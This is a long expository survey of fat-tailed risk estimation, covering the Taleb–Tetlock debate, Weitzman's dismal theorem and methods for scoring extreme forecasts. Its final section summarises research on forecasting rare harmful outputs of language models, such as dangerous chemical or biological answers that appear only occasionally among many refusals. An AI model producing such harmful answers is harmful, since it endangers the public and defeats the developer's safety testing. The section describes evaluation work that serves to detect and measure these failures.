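A trader in one of Taleb's books thinks the market will probably go up but bets on a fall. This makes sense if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because the average change is then −2.3%. Morgan Stanley got into trouble in 2007 by treating a property "collapse" as a single event. According to Taleb, the bank set up a position that would gain from a mild fall in prices but lose heavily from a severe one.

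Taleb also uses the multiplier to challenge the finding that people overestimate the probability of rare dangers. At α = 1.1, someone who multiplied a probability by 11 would get the right expected loss while appearing to misjudge the probability. This could explain the finding, but the calculation does not show that people in the experiments reasoned this way.

Yes-or-no forecasts are easier to evaluate than gains and losses. If each of n independent events has probability p of exceeding a threshold, the share that exceed it has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), however fat the tail. A forecaster's record on such questions therefore becomes reliable fairly quickly, whereas someone exposed to fat-tailed losses may need a far longer record to show skill.

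In their 2020 paper, Taleb and colleagues overstate how quickly the error in an estimated survival function (the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold K) shrinks as the number of observations, n, grows. They give the error as o(1/n), meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n. The usual estimate is the share of observations above K, and Taleb's own formula shows that its error shrinks as 1/√n. Even its variance shrinks only as 1/n. With a true probability of 1% and 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, about ten times 1/n. For an event with probability 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 observations leaves a standard error about as large as the probability itself.

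Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, consider the reverse calculation, from a probability to the loss exceeded with that probability. For a Pareto tail, this loss is

K = L · P^(−1/α)

where L is a constant that sets the scale. Halving the probability multiplies the loss by 2^(1/α), which is 1.26 for α = 3 and 3.1 for α = 0.617, the estimate for pandemics. They then suppose that P itself is uncertain and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), where a is a positive parameter, so the mean of K is finite only if α is greater than 1/a. They conclude that a small error in the probability can correspond to an infinite error in the loss.

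The mathematics is correct, but "small" needs qualifying. A beta distribution with a = 1 and a mean of 1% has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so the error is as large as the probability. With α = 0.617, the mean of K is then infinite. Seeing ten events in 1,000 observations would leave roughly the uncertainty of a beta distribution with a = 10 and the same mean. Its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, and the mean of K is only about a quarter higher than if the probability were known to be exactly 1%. The mean is infinite only when the forecaster cannot rule out probabilities very close to zero. This is often the case with rare disasters, but more data can change it.

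Taleb, Richman and colleagues also give a formula that suggests how probability forecasts could help to estimate losses:

G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, from x = K to infinity

The second term consists entirely of exceedance probabilities for higher thresholds. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability of exceeding K and a 0.05% probability of exceeding 10K. If the tail is Pareto, α is then 1.3 and the multiplier is 4.3. Raising the second probability to 0.08% makes the multiplier about 11, and raising it to 0.1% makes the expected loss infinite. Forecasts at several thresholds therefore contain information about losses, but it would take nearly 30,000 independent observations to tell 0.05% from 0.08% with reasonable confidence.

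### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock's best-known work is on "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments and whose methods others could learn. In their 2020 paper, Taleb and colleagues called this research a "masquerade" and objected to using tournaments, instead of extreme value theory, to estimate tails. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to estimate tails. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored them to improve analysts' probability judgements. It chose questions that would be settled soon, about outcomes to which experts gave probabilities between 10% and 90%.

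The tournaments included more than 400 questions over four years. The superforecasting team's average Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a control group and a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information. This is good evidence of skill on questions of this kind, but little evidence of skill on events with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

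Tetlock and colleagues' strongest argument is that governments cannot prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, so they have to decide which threats deserve money, partly by judging how probable each one is. Even a government that refuses to state probabilities relies on implicit ones when it makes these decisions. If nobody may dismiss a danger as too improbable, anyone with a frightening enough story can block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

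Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that "frivolous risk claims" exist and limit their precautionary advice to systemic risks that grow by multiplication. A contagious disease qualifies because each case can cause others, whereas one car accident does not cause a chain of further accidents. This is a useful way to sort risks without a numerical probability, but it cannot show which of many conceivable pathogens a government should prepare for first.

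False alarms also cost money. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical curves loosely based on tournament results. To catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would have to accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of real threats, they would have to accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases, compared with 96% for ordinary forecasters. Better forecasting reduces the number of false alarms for a given number of threats caught, but policymakers still have to decide how many to accept. Tetlock and colleagues therefore regard their research programme, which improves accuracy, as complementary to that of Taleb, who argues for a lower alarm threshold when the danger is systemic.

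The trade-off is much worse for rare threats. If one candidate threat in 1,000 is real, superforecasters who catch half the real ones will raise about 320 false alarms for each correct one, and ordinary forecasters about 620. Responding to every superforecaster alarm could still be worthwhile if each response cost less than about 1/320 of the loss it would prevent when the threat was real. That might be true of border checks but not of long lockdowns. The calculation optimistically assumes that skill on ordinary geopolitical questions carries over to rare disasters.

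Taleb, Richman and colleagues reject the language of false positives for risk and insurance. They are partly right, since a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down was not wrong to buy fire insurance. But whether the insurance is worth its price depends on the probability of a fire as well as the damage. Taleb, Richman and colleagues also deny that the programmes are complementary. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Taleb and Tetlock as recognising that they are, but Taleb's group reads it as making the opposite point.

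The two sides also use different examples to show how useful a more accurate probability is. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 after raising the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb, Richman and colleagues ask whether revising the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever change a practical decision. If the event's severity stays the same, the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, tenfold in the first example and by 13% in the second. A tenfold rise could justify measures that had seemed too expensive, but a 13% rise will rarely change a decision.

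Taleb accepts that yes-or-no forecasts suit elections, some medical prognoses and other outcomes that really have only two values. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. They also agree with Taleb that estimating the tail of a distribution requires other measures of accuracy, and say that nobody had tested whether their selection and training methods work for tail risks.

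Tetlock and colleagues announced studies, with Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov, in which superforecasters and specialists would estimate the probability of catastrophes and of shorter-term warning signs. Such studies can show whether people who forecast the warning signs well also agree about the catastrophes. But forecasters who agree could still be wrong, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such rare events. The studies can therefore help set priorities, but they cannot yet resolve Taleb's doubts about tail probabilities.

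### The dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues argue that the worst risks require precaution whatever the trade-offs. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which they interpret as showing that weighing trade-offs is a mistake when the risk is existential.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) uses C for consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, as a multiple of today's. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and a standard assumption sets its value at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

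If the logarithm of C is normal with a known standard deviation, the mean of C^(−η) is finite. But people must estimate the standard deviation from limited evidence, and averaging over its possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student's t, which has a power-law tail. As ln C falls, its probability density declines only as a power, while C^(−η) grows exponentially, so the mean is infinite for any finite number of observations. This tail is heavier than a power law in consumption itself, because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption.

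Weitzman keeps the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption finite by setting a lower limit on consumption. That limit depends on a parameter λ, which measures how much people would pay, relative to their consumption, for a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The dismal theorem states that the expected value grows without bound as λ does. Estimates of λ are around 100 for an individual's own death. It should be much higher for the end of civilisation, but nobody knows how much higher.

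With η = 2, Weitzman's assumptions imply that a society would give up the following share of its consumption to remove a probability q of catastrophe:

qλ/(1 + qλ)

Weitzman calculates that the share is 83% for q = 0.5% and λ = 1,000. With the same q, it is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. The share therefore depends heavily on λ, which climate data cannot provide. It depends just as much on the probability q, because only the product qλ matters. With λ at 1,000, reducing q from 0.5% to 0.05% lowers the share from 83% to 33%, so a better probability estimate would be valuable even here.

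The climate economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) uses the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion to illustrate one problem. If the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay even when the probability of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

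Nordhaus also shows that the expected value can be finite even when the tail is fat. The mean of C^(−η) is the moment of order η of 1/C, so it is finite if the tail exponent of 1/C exceeds η. Nordhaus estimated this exponent from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimate was 4.2 for falls of more than about 15%, but 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls of more than 70%.

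Nordhaus concludes that the tail is probably not fat enough to produce an infinite result. He calculates that an exponent of 3 would do so only if η were at least 4. This seems to be a slip, because the formula uses the exponent of the density near zero consumption, which is one lower than the exponent of the survival function that he estimated. The correct threshold for η is 3. With η = 2, the estimated exponent for the largest falls is only half a standard error above the point at which the mean becomes infinite, so the evidence is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. The data also contain no global collapse, the event that matters most here.

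Robert Pindyck of MIT challenges the theorem's other assumption, that the value of extra consumption has no upper limit. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he argues that this assumption makes little sense. With a limit, the expected value is finite even if the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending on emission cuts than a fat-tailed one. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2009), he fitted thin-tailed gamma distributions to published estimates of warming and its economic effects, and found that willingness to pay to limit warming was generally below 2% of consumption.

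In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replies that his basic ideas do not depend on the particular mathematics. Economists know little about the damage from very high temperatures, and equally plausible assumptions about it can lead to very different policies. Weitzman adds that Nordhaus's own climate models use the type of utility function that Nordhaus criticises. The reply is strong against anyone who trusts the standard models, but it does more to show that the right policy is uncertain than to justify any particular level of caution.

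### From an unknown loss to a decision

Weitzman draws more modest policy conclusions than Taleb and colleagues do. He warns against abandoning cost-benefit analysis, recommends judging each risk separately, and writes of the questions the theorem raises, "I simply do not know the full answers". He argues that a large asteroid impact is thousands of times less likely than a climate cataclysm, and that catastrophic harm from genetically modified crops is also much less likely. Tetlock and colleagues consider probability judgements of this kind unavoidable, but these are very rough. Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's method of combining climate studies exaggerates the probability of extreme warming.

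Decision-makers cannot use an infinite expected loss to choose what to do. Suppose losses have a tail exponent of 0.9, and a preventive measure would stop half of them at random. The expected loss is infinite with or without the measure, so comparing expected losses cannot show that the measure helps. Comparing survival functions can, because the measure halves the probability of exceeding any given high level, but this comparison does not show how much the measure is worth.

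Precautions can also have fat-tailed losses. Weitzman asks how to compare the worst outcomes of climate change with those of nuclear power or geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale changes to the climate. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without a precaution, comparing expected losses gives no reason to choose either. Nordhaus adds that the dismal theorem does not include policies. If no available policy can stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss.

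Nordhaus suggests a practical way to test how much the tail matters to a decision. Engineers deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings could first consider only earthquakes with a yearly probability of at least 1%, then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance settles, they can use it without knowing the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing, the analysis has no optimal answer, and they need some other basis for choosing a distance.

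Taleb and colleagues have a better argument for precaution, which does not depend on an infinite mean. They compare existential risk to Russian roulette, in which a player who loses cannot play again. A yearly extinction risk of 1% leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century, while a risk of 0.1% leaves a 90% chance. This is a good reason to give irreversible losses special weight, whether or not the tail is fat. But how urgent the danger is, and how much to spend on reducing it, still depend on its probability.

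When the expected loss is finite but uncertain, the decision may depend on only part of the range. For example, estimates of the mean death toll of pandemics that kill more than 200,000 people ranged from 14 million to 147 million. A measure that prevented a random 1% of these pandemics would save, on average, between 140,000 and about 1.5 million lives for each such pandemic that would otherwise occur. If saving 140,000 lives justifies the cost, a health ministry can act without a better estimate of the tail. If the measure must save a million lives to be worthwhile, the ministry has to judge how likely the very worst pandemics are, and the historical record is little help.

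## Distribution forecasts of future extremes and how to check them

A health ministry judging how likely the worst pandemics are needs probabilities for a range of death tolls, which a point forecast does not provide. A predictive distribution uses the observations so far to assign probabilities to all possible values of the next one. For extremes, it usually describes the next value above a high threshold.

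A forecast of future extremes has to account for both uncertainty about the tail's parameters and the randomness of the next event, which would remain even if the parameters were known. A confidence interval for a return level reflects only the uncertainty about the parameters, so Padoan and Rizzelli recommend forecasting the whole distribution of future exceedances.

### From a fitted tail to the next exceedance

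The method starts by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) to the excesses over a threshold. The frequentist version treats the estimates of ξ and σ as exact. The Bayesian version averages over pairs of values, weighted by their posterior probability, as in the analysis of Venezuelan rainfall. Threshold stability then gives forecasts for exceedances of higher thresholds, including thresholds above every recorded value.

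In the earlier example, the insurer has a threshold of €10 million and a scale of €5 million. With ξ fixed at 0.5, one in 100 losses above the threshold exceeds €100 million, and one in 1,000 exceeds €316 million. If ξ is instead equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, each about one standard error from 0.5, averaging the two resulting distributions raises these levels to about €118 million and €558 million.

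Padoan and Rizzelli prove that both versions approach the true distribution of exceedances as data accumulate. The basic results require independent observations, a ξ above −0.5, and a distribution smooth enough for its excesses to approach the GPD at a regular rate. The number of exceedances, k, must grow with the sample but become a smaller share of it, and the forecast must not reach too far into the tail for that k. Under these conditions, the probability that a 95% predictive interval contains the next exceedance approaches 95%.

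For a fat tail, the theorem's bound on the error in that probability shrinks roughly as k^(−1/4), where k is the number of exceedances, so making the bound ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many exceedances. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but with 25 exceedances the theorem gives little assurance that the error is small.

The predictive distribution also yields point forecasts of value at risk, estimated by one of its high quantiles, and of expected shortfall, estimated by the mean of the predicted losses beyond that quantile. The quantile exists for any ξ, but the mean is finite only if ξ is below 1. For a Bayesian forecast of the mean to be finite, the prior must rule out values of 1 or more and give very little weight to values just below 1. Even a prior spread evenly up to 1 would make the expected shortfall infinite. A finite Bayesian forecast therefore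 depends partly on an assumption the analyst made before looking at the data.

### Milan temperatures and Dow Jones losses

Padoan and Rizzelli applied the method to daily maximum temperatures in Milan on 3,140 summer days between 1991 and 2023. The temperature exceeded 34 °C on 169 of those days, and the record was 38.3 °C, in August 2003. The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ was −0.34, which implies an upper limit of 38.8 °C. The Bayesian 95% interval for that limit ran from 38.4 to 42.5 °C. The table shows forecasts for a day that exceeds each of four thresholds. The Bayesian intervals also allow for uncertainty about the three higher thresholds, which the model has to estimate.

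| Threshold, by maximum likelihood (°C) | Share of summer days above it | 95% interval, maximum likelihood (°C) | 95% interval, Bayesian (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.0 | 5.4% | 34.1–37.5 | 34.1–37.6 |
| 36.4 | 0.71% | 36.4–37.9 | 36.4–39.1 |
| 37.2 | 0.22% | 37.2–38.2 | 37.0–40.2 |
| 37.6 | 0.09% | 37.6–38.4 | 37.4–41.6 |

The two methods agree at 34 °C, where data are plentiful. At the highest threshold, the Bayesian interval is about five times as wide because the other method treats the estimated upper limit as exact. The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave showed how badly an estimated upper limit can fail.

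Another check compares a forecast with the 36 °C that Milan reached on 12 August 2024. The point forecast was about 36.8 °C, and the Bayesian interval ran from 34.6 to 38.9 °C. The interval contains the observed temperature, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. The point forecast is the level that one day in 225 exceeds, and 12 August was the 225th day of the year. But the data contain only summer days, and 225 of them span nearly two summers. The analysis also treats hot days as independent and leaves out any warming trend.

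For the Dow Jones share index, they used 8,785 daily returns from 1985 to 2019. Like McNeil and Frey, they fitted the tail to the residuals of a GARCH volatility model, using 1,000 days at a time. They forecast the loss that one day in 1,000 exceeds, with a 99% predictive interval for losses that large. The forecasts tracked the bursts of volatility, and the intervals contained all the observed peaks. However, only about nine days in the whole series should exceed such a level, and intervals that covered only 90% of these losses would still contain all nine about 39% of the time.

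Over the last 1,000 days, Hill's estimator gave a ξ of about 1 for the residuals, compared with 0.35 for the raw returns. This is surprising, because removing changes in volatility usually makes the tail thinner. If the estimate is right, the expected shortfall is infinite and only the quantile forecasts are usable.

### Deaths in European climate disasters

Pacifici and colleagues used the Bayesian version for European climate disasters and extended it to deaths, which come in whole numbers. Their discrete GPD treats a death toll as a continuous quantity rounded down, so the probability of exactly z deaths above the threshold is the survival function at z minus its value at z + 1. Rounding matters most for small counts and makes little difference here, because the scale was about 1,760 deaths.

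They fitted the model to the 67 largest of 4,039 daily records, using a threshold of 418 deaths. The posterior mean of ξ was 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.91. For a day whose death toll exceeds the level that one record in 1,000 exceeds, they forecast between about 8,600 and 120,000 deaths with 95% probability. The deadliest day on record, in Italy in July 2003, had 20,089 deaths.

Pacifici and colleagues conclude that the expected number of deaths is finite, because the interval for ξ excludes 1. But their predictive distribution has an infinite mean. Their prior allows values of ξ above 1, so the posterior gives those values a small probability, and any positive probability makes the mean infinite. The forecast intervals are still finite because they depend only on quantiles.

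For the same reason, Cirillo's advice against standard forecasting applies to the mean when ξ may be 1 or more, but it does not rule out forecasting the distribution. For the next pandemic with more than 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb's fitted parameters, with world population as the limit, give a 95% interval from about 230,000 to 280 million deaths. If ξ is equally likely to be one standard error above or below their estimate, the upper end rises to about 400 million. This range is too wide to determine how many hospital beds to build, but giving it is more honest than giving a mean of 57 million or no number. Whether to rely on it depends on whether its probabilities are right.

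Pacifici and colleagues checked their loss forecasts against two floods in 2024, which cost about $5 billion in southern Germany and $11 billion around Valencia. Both losses fell within the predictive intervals, which ran from about €4 billion to €34 billion. But these floods were already known to be major disasters, and choosing test cases for that reason can make a forecast look better than it is.

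### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after they failed to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people three years earlier. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in November 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate how the public pays attention to forecasts only after a disaster. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, the best strategy for a forecaster is to predict disaster every time.

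They demonstrate this with a simulation in which each outcome is normally distributed around a mean that varies from case to case. A "perfect" forecaster knows that mean. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" knows the mean but always adds 2.5 to it. Lower scores in the table are better.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
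|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Many of those outcomes were high by chance, so even a perfect forecast is usually too low for them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries have sold out by noon. Sound forecasts will look too low on those days.

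The last two columns use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ w(z)·[F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz, with w(z) = 1

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. This score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. Keeping only cases with outcomes above some level destroys this property. The best report is then the true distribution restricted to values above that level, as if an extreme outcome were certain.

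A safer way to emphasise extremes is to keep every case and set w(z) to zero below a high threshold. The score then penalises a forecaster who gives a high probability to an extreme outcome whenever that outcome does not occur. With a threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The ranking is correct again, although the first two scores barely differ.

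Weighting the score does not add information about the tail. Lerch and colleagues compared a normal forecast with a fatter-tailed Student's t forecast, using samples in which about five observations were expected to fall in the tail. Weighted scores generally identified the correct forecast no more reliably than the ordinary logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome. This is partly because a difference in logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. When one of two specified distributions is correct, no test at a given error rate identifies it more reliably than the likelihood ratio test.

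Forecasts that apply only to values above a threshold, like those for Milan, avoid the dilemma if the evaluator fixes the threshold beforehand and includes every exceedance. The evaluator then has to check separately how often exceedances happen.

### Why a good score can hide a bad tail

Even when averaged over unlimited data, a proper score can barely distinguish a correct tail from a badly wrong one. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this for every proper score with finite expected values in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. For any true distribution, if a fatter-tailed alternative is available, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score within any chosen margin of the best possible, however small the margin.

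The proof mixes a small amount of a fatter-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a forecaster gives that distribution 99% weight and a GPD with scale 1 and ξ = 0.5 the remaining weight, λ = 0.01. The expected CRPS worsens by λ² times the integrated squared difference between the two distribution functions, which is 0.057 here, so it rises only from 0.5 to about 0.500006. Yet the forecast probability of a loss above 20 is about 1 in 12,000, while the true probability is about 1 in 500 million.

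This difference in scores would reach two standard errors only after about 375,000 observations. By then the forecast would have implied about 31 losses above 20, and almost certainly none would have occurred. Counting losses above 20 would have revealed the error much sooner.

The same mixture shows why no score can reward forecasters for reporting the correct ξ. Any mixture of the two distributions has ξ = 0.5, however little weight the GPD has. Suppose the expected score were better for a report of 0 under the exponential distribution and for a report of 0.5 under the GPD. The difference between the two expected scores is linear in λ, so at some mixture the two reports score equally well, even though only 0.5 is correct. Brehmer and Strokorb add that practical users usually need a high quantile or an expected shortfall, which are easier to evaluate.

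Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once does not solve the problem. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists the same problem among the limitations of evaluating machine-learning forecasts with proper scores.

### Scoring expected shortfall

Value at risk is a quantile, so the pinball loss can score forecasts of it, but no such score exists for expected shortfall alone. Suppose portfolio A always loses 10, while portfolio B loses 20 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. Expected shortfall, taken here as the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes, is 10 for both. A score for expected shortfall would have to make 10 the best forecast for each, and therefore also for a portfolio chosen between them by a coin toss. But that portfolio loses 20 with probability 2.5% and 10 with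 probability 50%, so its expected shortfall is 12.5.

The two portfolios have different values at risk, 10 for A and 0 for B. Once the value at risk is fixed, expected shortfall is simply the mean of the losses beyond it, and a mean can be scored. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) makes this point. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, go further and give scores for the two forecasts together. One of them, for a return r, is

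(I − α)(v − r) + exp(s)·[I·(v − r)/α + s − v − 1]

Here v is the forecast value at risk and s the forecast expected shortfall, both written as returns, so that large losses are negative. The probability level is α, and I is 1 if r is at most v and 0 otherwise. The expected score is lowest when both forecasts are correct.

Fissler and colleagues used this type of score to compare a bank's own model with a standard one over 250 simulated days. When the bank's model used more information, the test confirmed in 87% of 10,000 simulations that it was better. When the standard model used more information, the bank's model still tended to pass traditional tests, because those tests don't compare it with another model.

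These results do not show that 250 days are enough to evaluate a tail. Only about six of them should fall beyond the 2.5% value at risk, and the two models differed mainly in whether they used each day's average return. The simulated returns were also normally distributed.

### Checking the tail directly

Allen and colleagues propose checking whether forecasts are reliable above a high threshold t. The first check is to divide the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. The ratio should be close to 1, and a ratio of 2 means that outcomes exceeded t twice as often as forecast.

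Their other check concerns how large the exceedances are. For each outcome y above t, it calculates

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

If the forecasts are right, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tail is too thin. Both checks are necessary, because a forecaster who halves every probability above t still describes the size of exceedances correctly but gets their frequency wrong. If the forecast and the outcome both have GPD tails and the frequency is right, the forecast passes the second check in the limit exactly when its shape and scale are right.

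One study tested 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two of the methods corrected the output of a weather model, one with a logistic distribution and the other with a generalised extreme value distribution (GEV). The logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better, but their tail was clearly too thin. The GEV forecasts were much more reliable for heavy rain, although not perfect. At a threshold of 15 millimetres, the forecast sizes of exceedances passed the test easily (p = 0.83), but their forecast frequency was doubtful (p = 0.04). The tests assume independent observations, but one storm can affect many stations, so the tests may reject good forecasts too often.

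A forecast can pass both checks without being very informative. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day may be well calibrated but cannot warn of tomorrow's storm. Allen and colleagues therefore prefer calibrated forecasts that remain reliable when the evaluator considers more information.

These checks can also be used to train forecast models. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the score that a model minimises during training. The penalty addresses the problem that a model can be well calibrated overall but unreliable in the tail. Measuring the penalty still requires enough extreme observations.

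The number of exceedances needed depends on the size of the error to be detected. With m expected exceedances, the frequency ratio has a standard error of about 1/√m, or 20% for 25 exceedances and 5% for 400. For the sizes, a common test of even spread detects an error when the observed and expected proportions differ by at least about 1.36/√m. By this test, distinguishing an exponential tail from a GPD with the same scale and ξ = 0.5 takes about 140 exceedances. Distinguishing a ξ of 0.9 from 1.1, and so a finite mean from an infinite one, takes about 1,800.

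The rainfall data covered two years of forecasts and included roughly 2,400 exceedances of 5 millimetres, 800 of 10 millimetres and 400 of 15 millimetres. Cirillo and Taleb's list contains 25 pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths over nearly 2,500 years, and there is no predictive distribution to check against any of them.

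## Forecasting rare failures of language models

The developer of a language model can check a forecast against thousands of generated test queries, whereas nobody can rerun history to observe more pandemics. A language model writes text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it calculates. The same query can therefore produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer.

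Test data usually don't include the worst case. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that models are evaluated on thousands of examples but may process billions of queries a day once deployed. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, but a deployment of ten billion would include it about a hundred times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events never observed in development are likely to become prominent once a model is in use.

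### The Gumbel-tail method

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "elicitation probability" of a query, p, the probability that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. This probability distinguishes riskier queries from safer ones even when no test answer is harmful. A query with p = 0.001 will usually pass ten trials, but it is much more likely to cause a failure than one with p = 0.000001. The paper aims to forecast the highest p among n deployed queries, which is a block maximum with the whole deployment as the block.

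They convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast made on this scale always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. They then assume that the highest scores behave like those of a distribution whose maxima are of the Gumbel type. The logarithm of the survival function is then nearly a straight line in the upper tail:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

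A least-squares fit to the ten highest test scores gives a and b. Setting S = 1/n then gives −(ln n + b)/a as the score that one query in n exceeds. For the corresponding probability p, −ln p shrinks as a power of n.

The theorem for maxima allows three types of limit, so choosing the Gumbel type needs a separate reason. An unjustified Gumbel assumption made the Venezuelan rainfall of 1999 look almost impossible. Jones and colleagues support their choice by analogy with training, where a language model's average prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computation used. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

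The assumption is less restrictive than it was for rainfall, because it applies to the score. The same straight line implies that p itself has a reversed Weibull tail with shape parameter ξ = 1/a and an upper limit of exactly 1. A probability certainly cannot exceed 1, whereas the fitted temperature limits that failed in 2021 were only estimates. But the true limit may be lower than 1. If no query that users might send has an elicitation probability above 0.2, a rising line will still forecast values close to 1 for a large enough deployment.

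### A small extrapolation

In this invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The ten highest scores range roughly from the level that one query in 100 exceeds to the level that one in 1,000 exceeds. The fitted line passes through the values in the first two rows of the table, and the values in the other rows are extrapolated from it.

| Share of queries above the level | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
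|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 0.000001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.69, which halves −ln p. Sampling one answer to each test query would almost certainly have revealed no failures, but the forecast failure probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10%.

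The probability of at least one failure is higher still, because the small probabilities of many queries add up. If users send 100,000 queries and receive one answer to each, this line implies 0.57 failures on average and a 44% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. They found it can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

With ten scores, even an efficient estimator of the slope would have a standard error of about a third of the slope. Changing the rise per tenfold increase up or down by a third, while holding the 1-in-1,000 level fixed, moves the forecast for 100,000 queries to 3% or 23%. This range is much narrower than the corresponding ranges for pandemic deaths because the forecast cannot exceed 1.

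The forecast is also a return level, so the worst of n queries will exceed it 63% of the time even if the line is exactly right. A developer who wants a cautious estimate for the worst query should add a margin.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. They then used a test set of at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

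For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which treats −ln p as lognormal. That method extrapolates from typical queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the most dangerous ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Method | Test queries | 10,000 deployed | 50,000 deployed | 90,000 deployed |
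|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail | 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Gumbel-tail | 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| Gumbel-tail | 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Lognormal | 100 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Lognormal | 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

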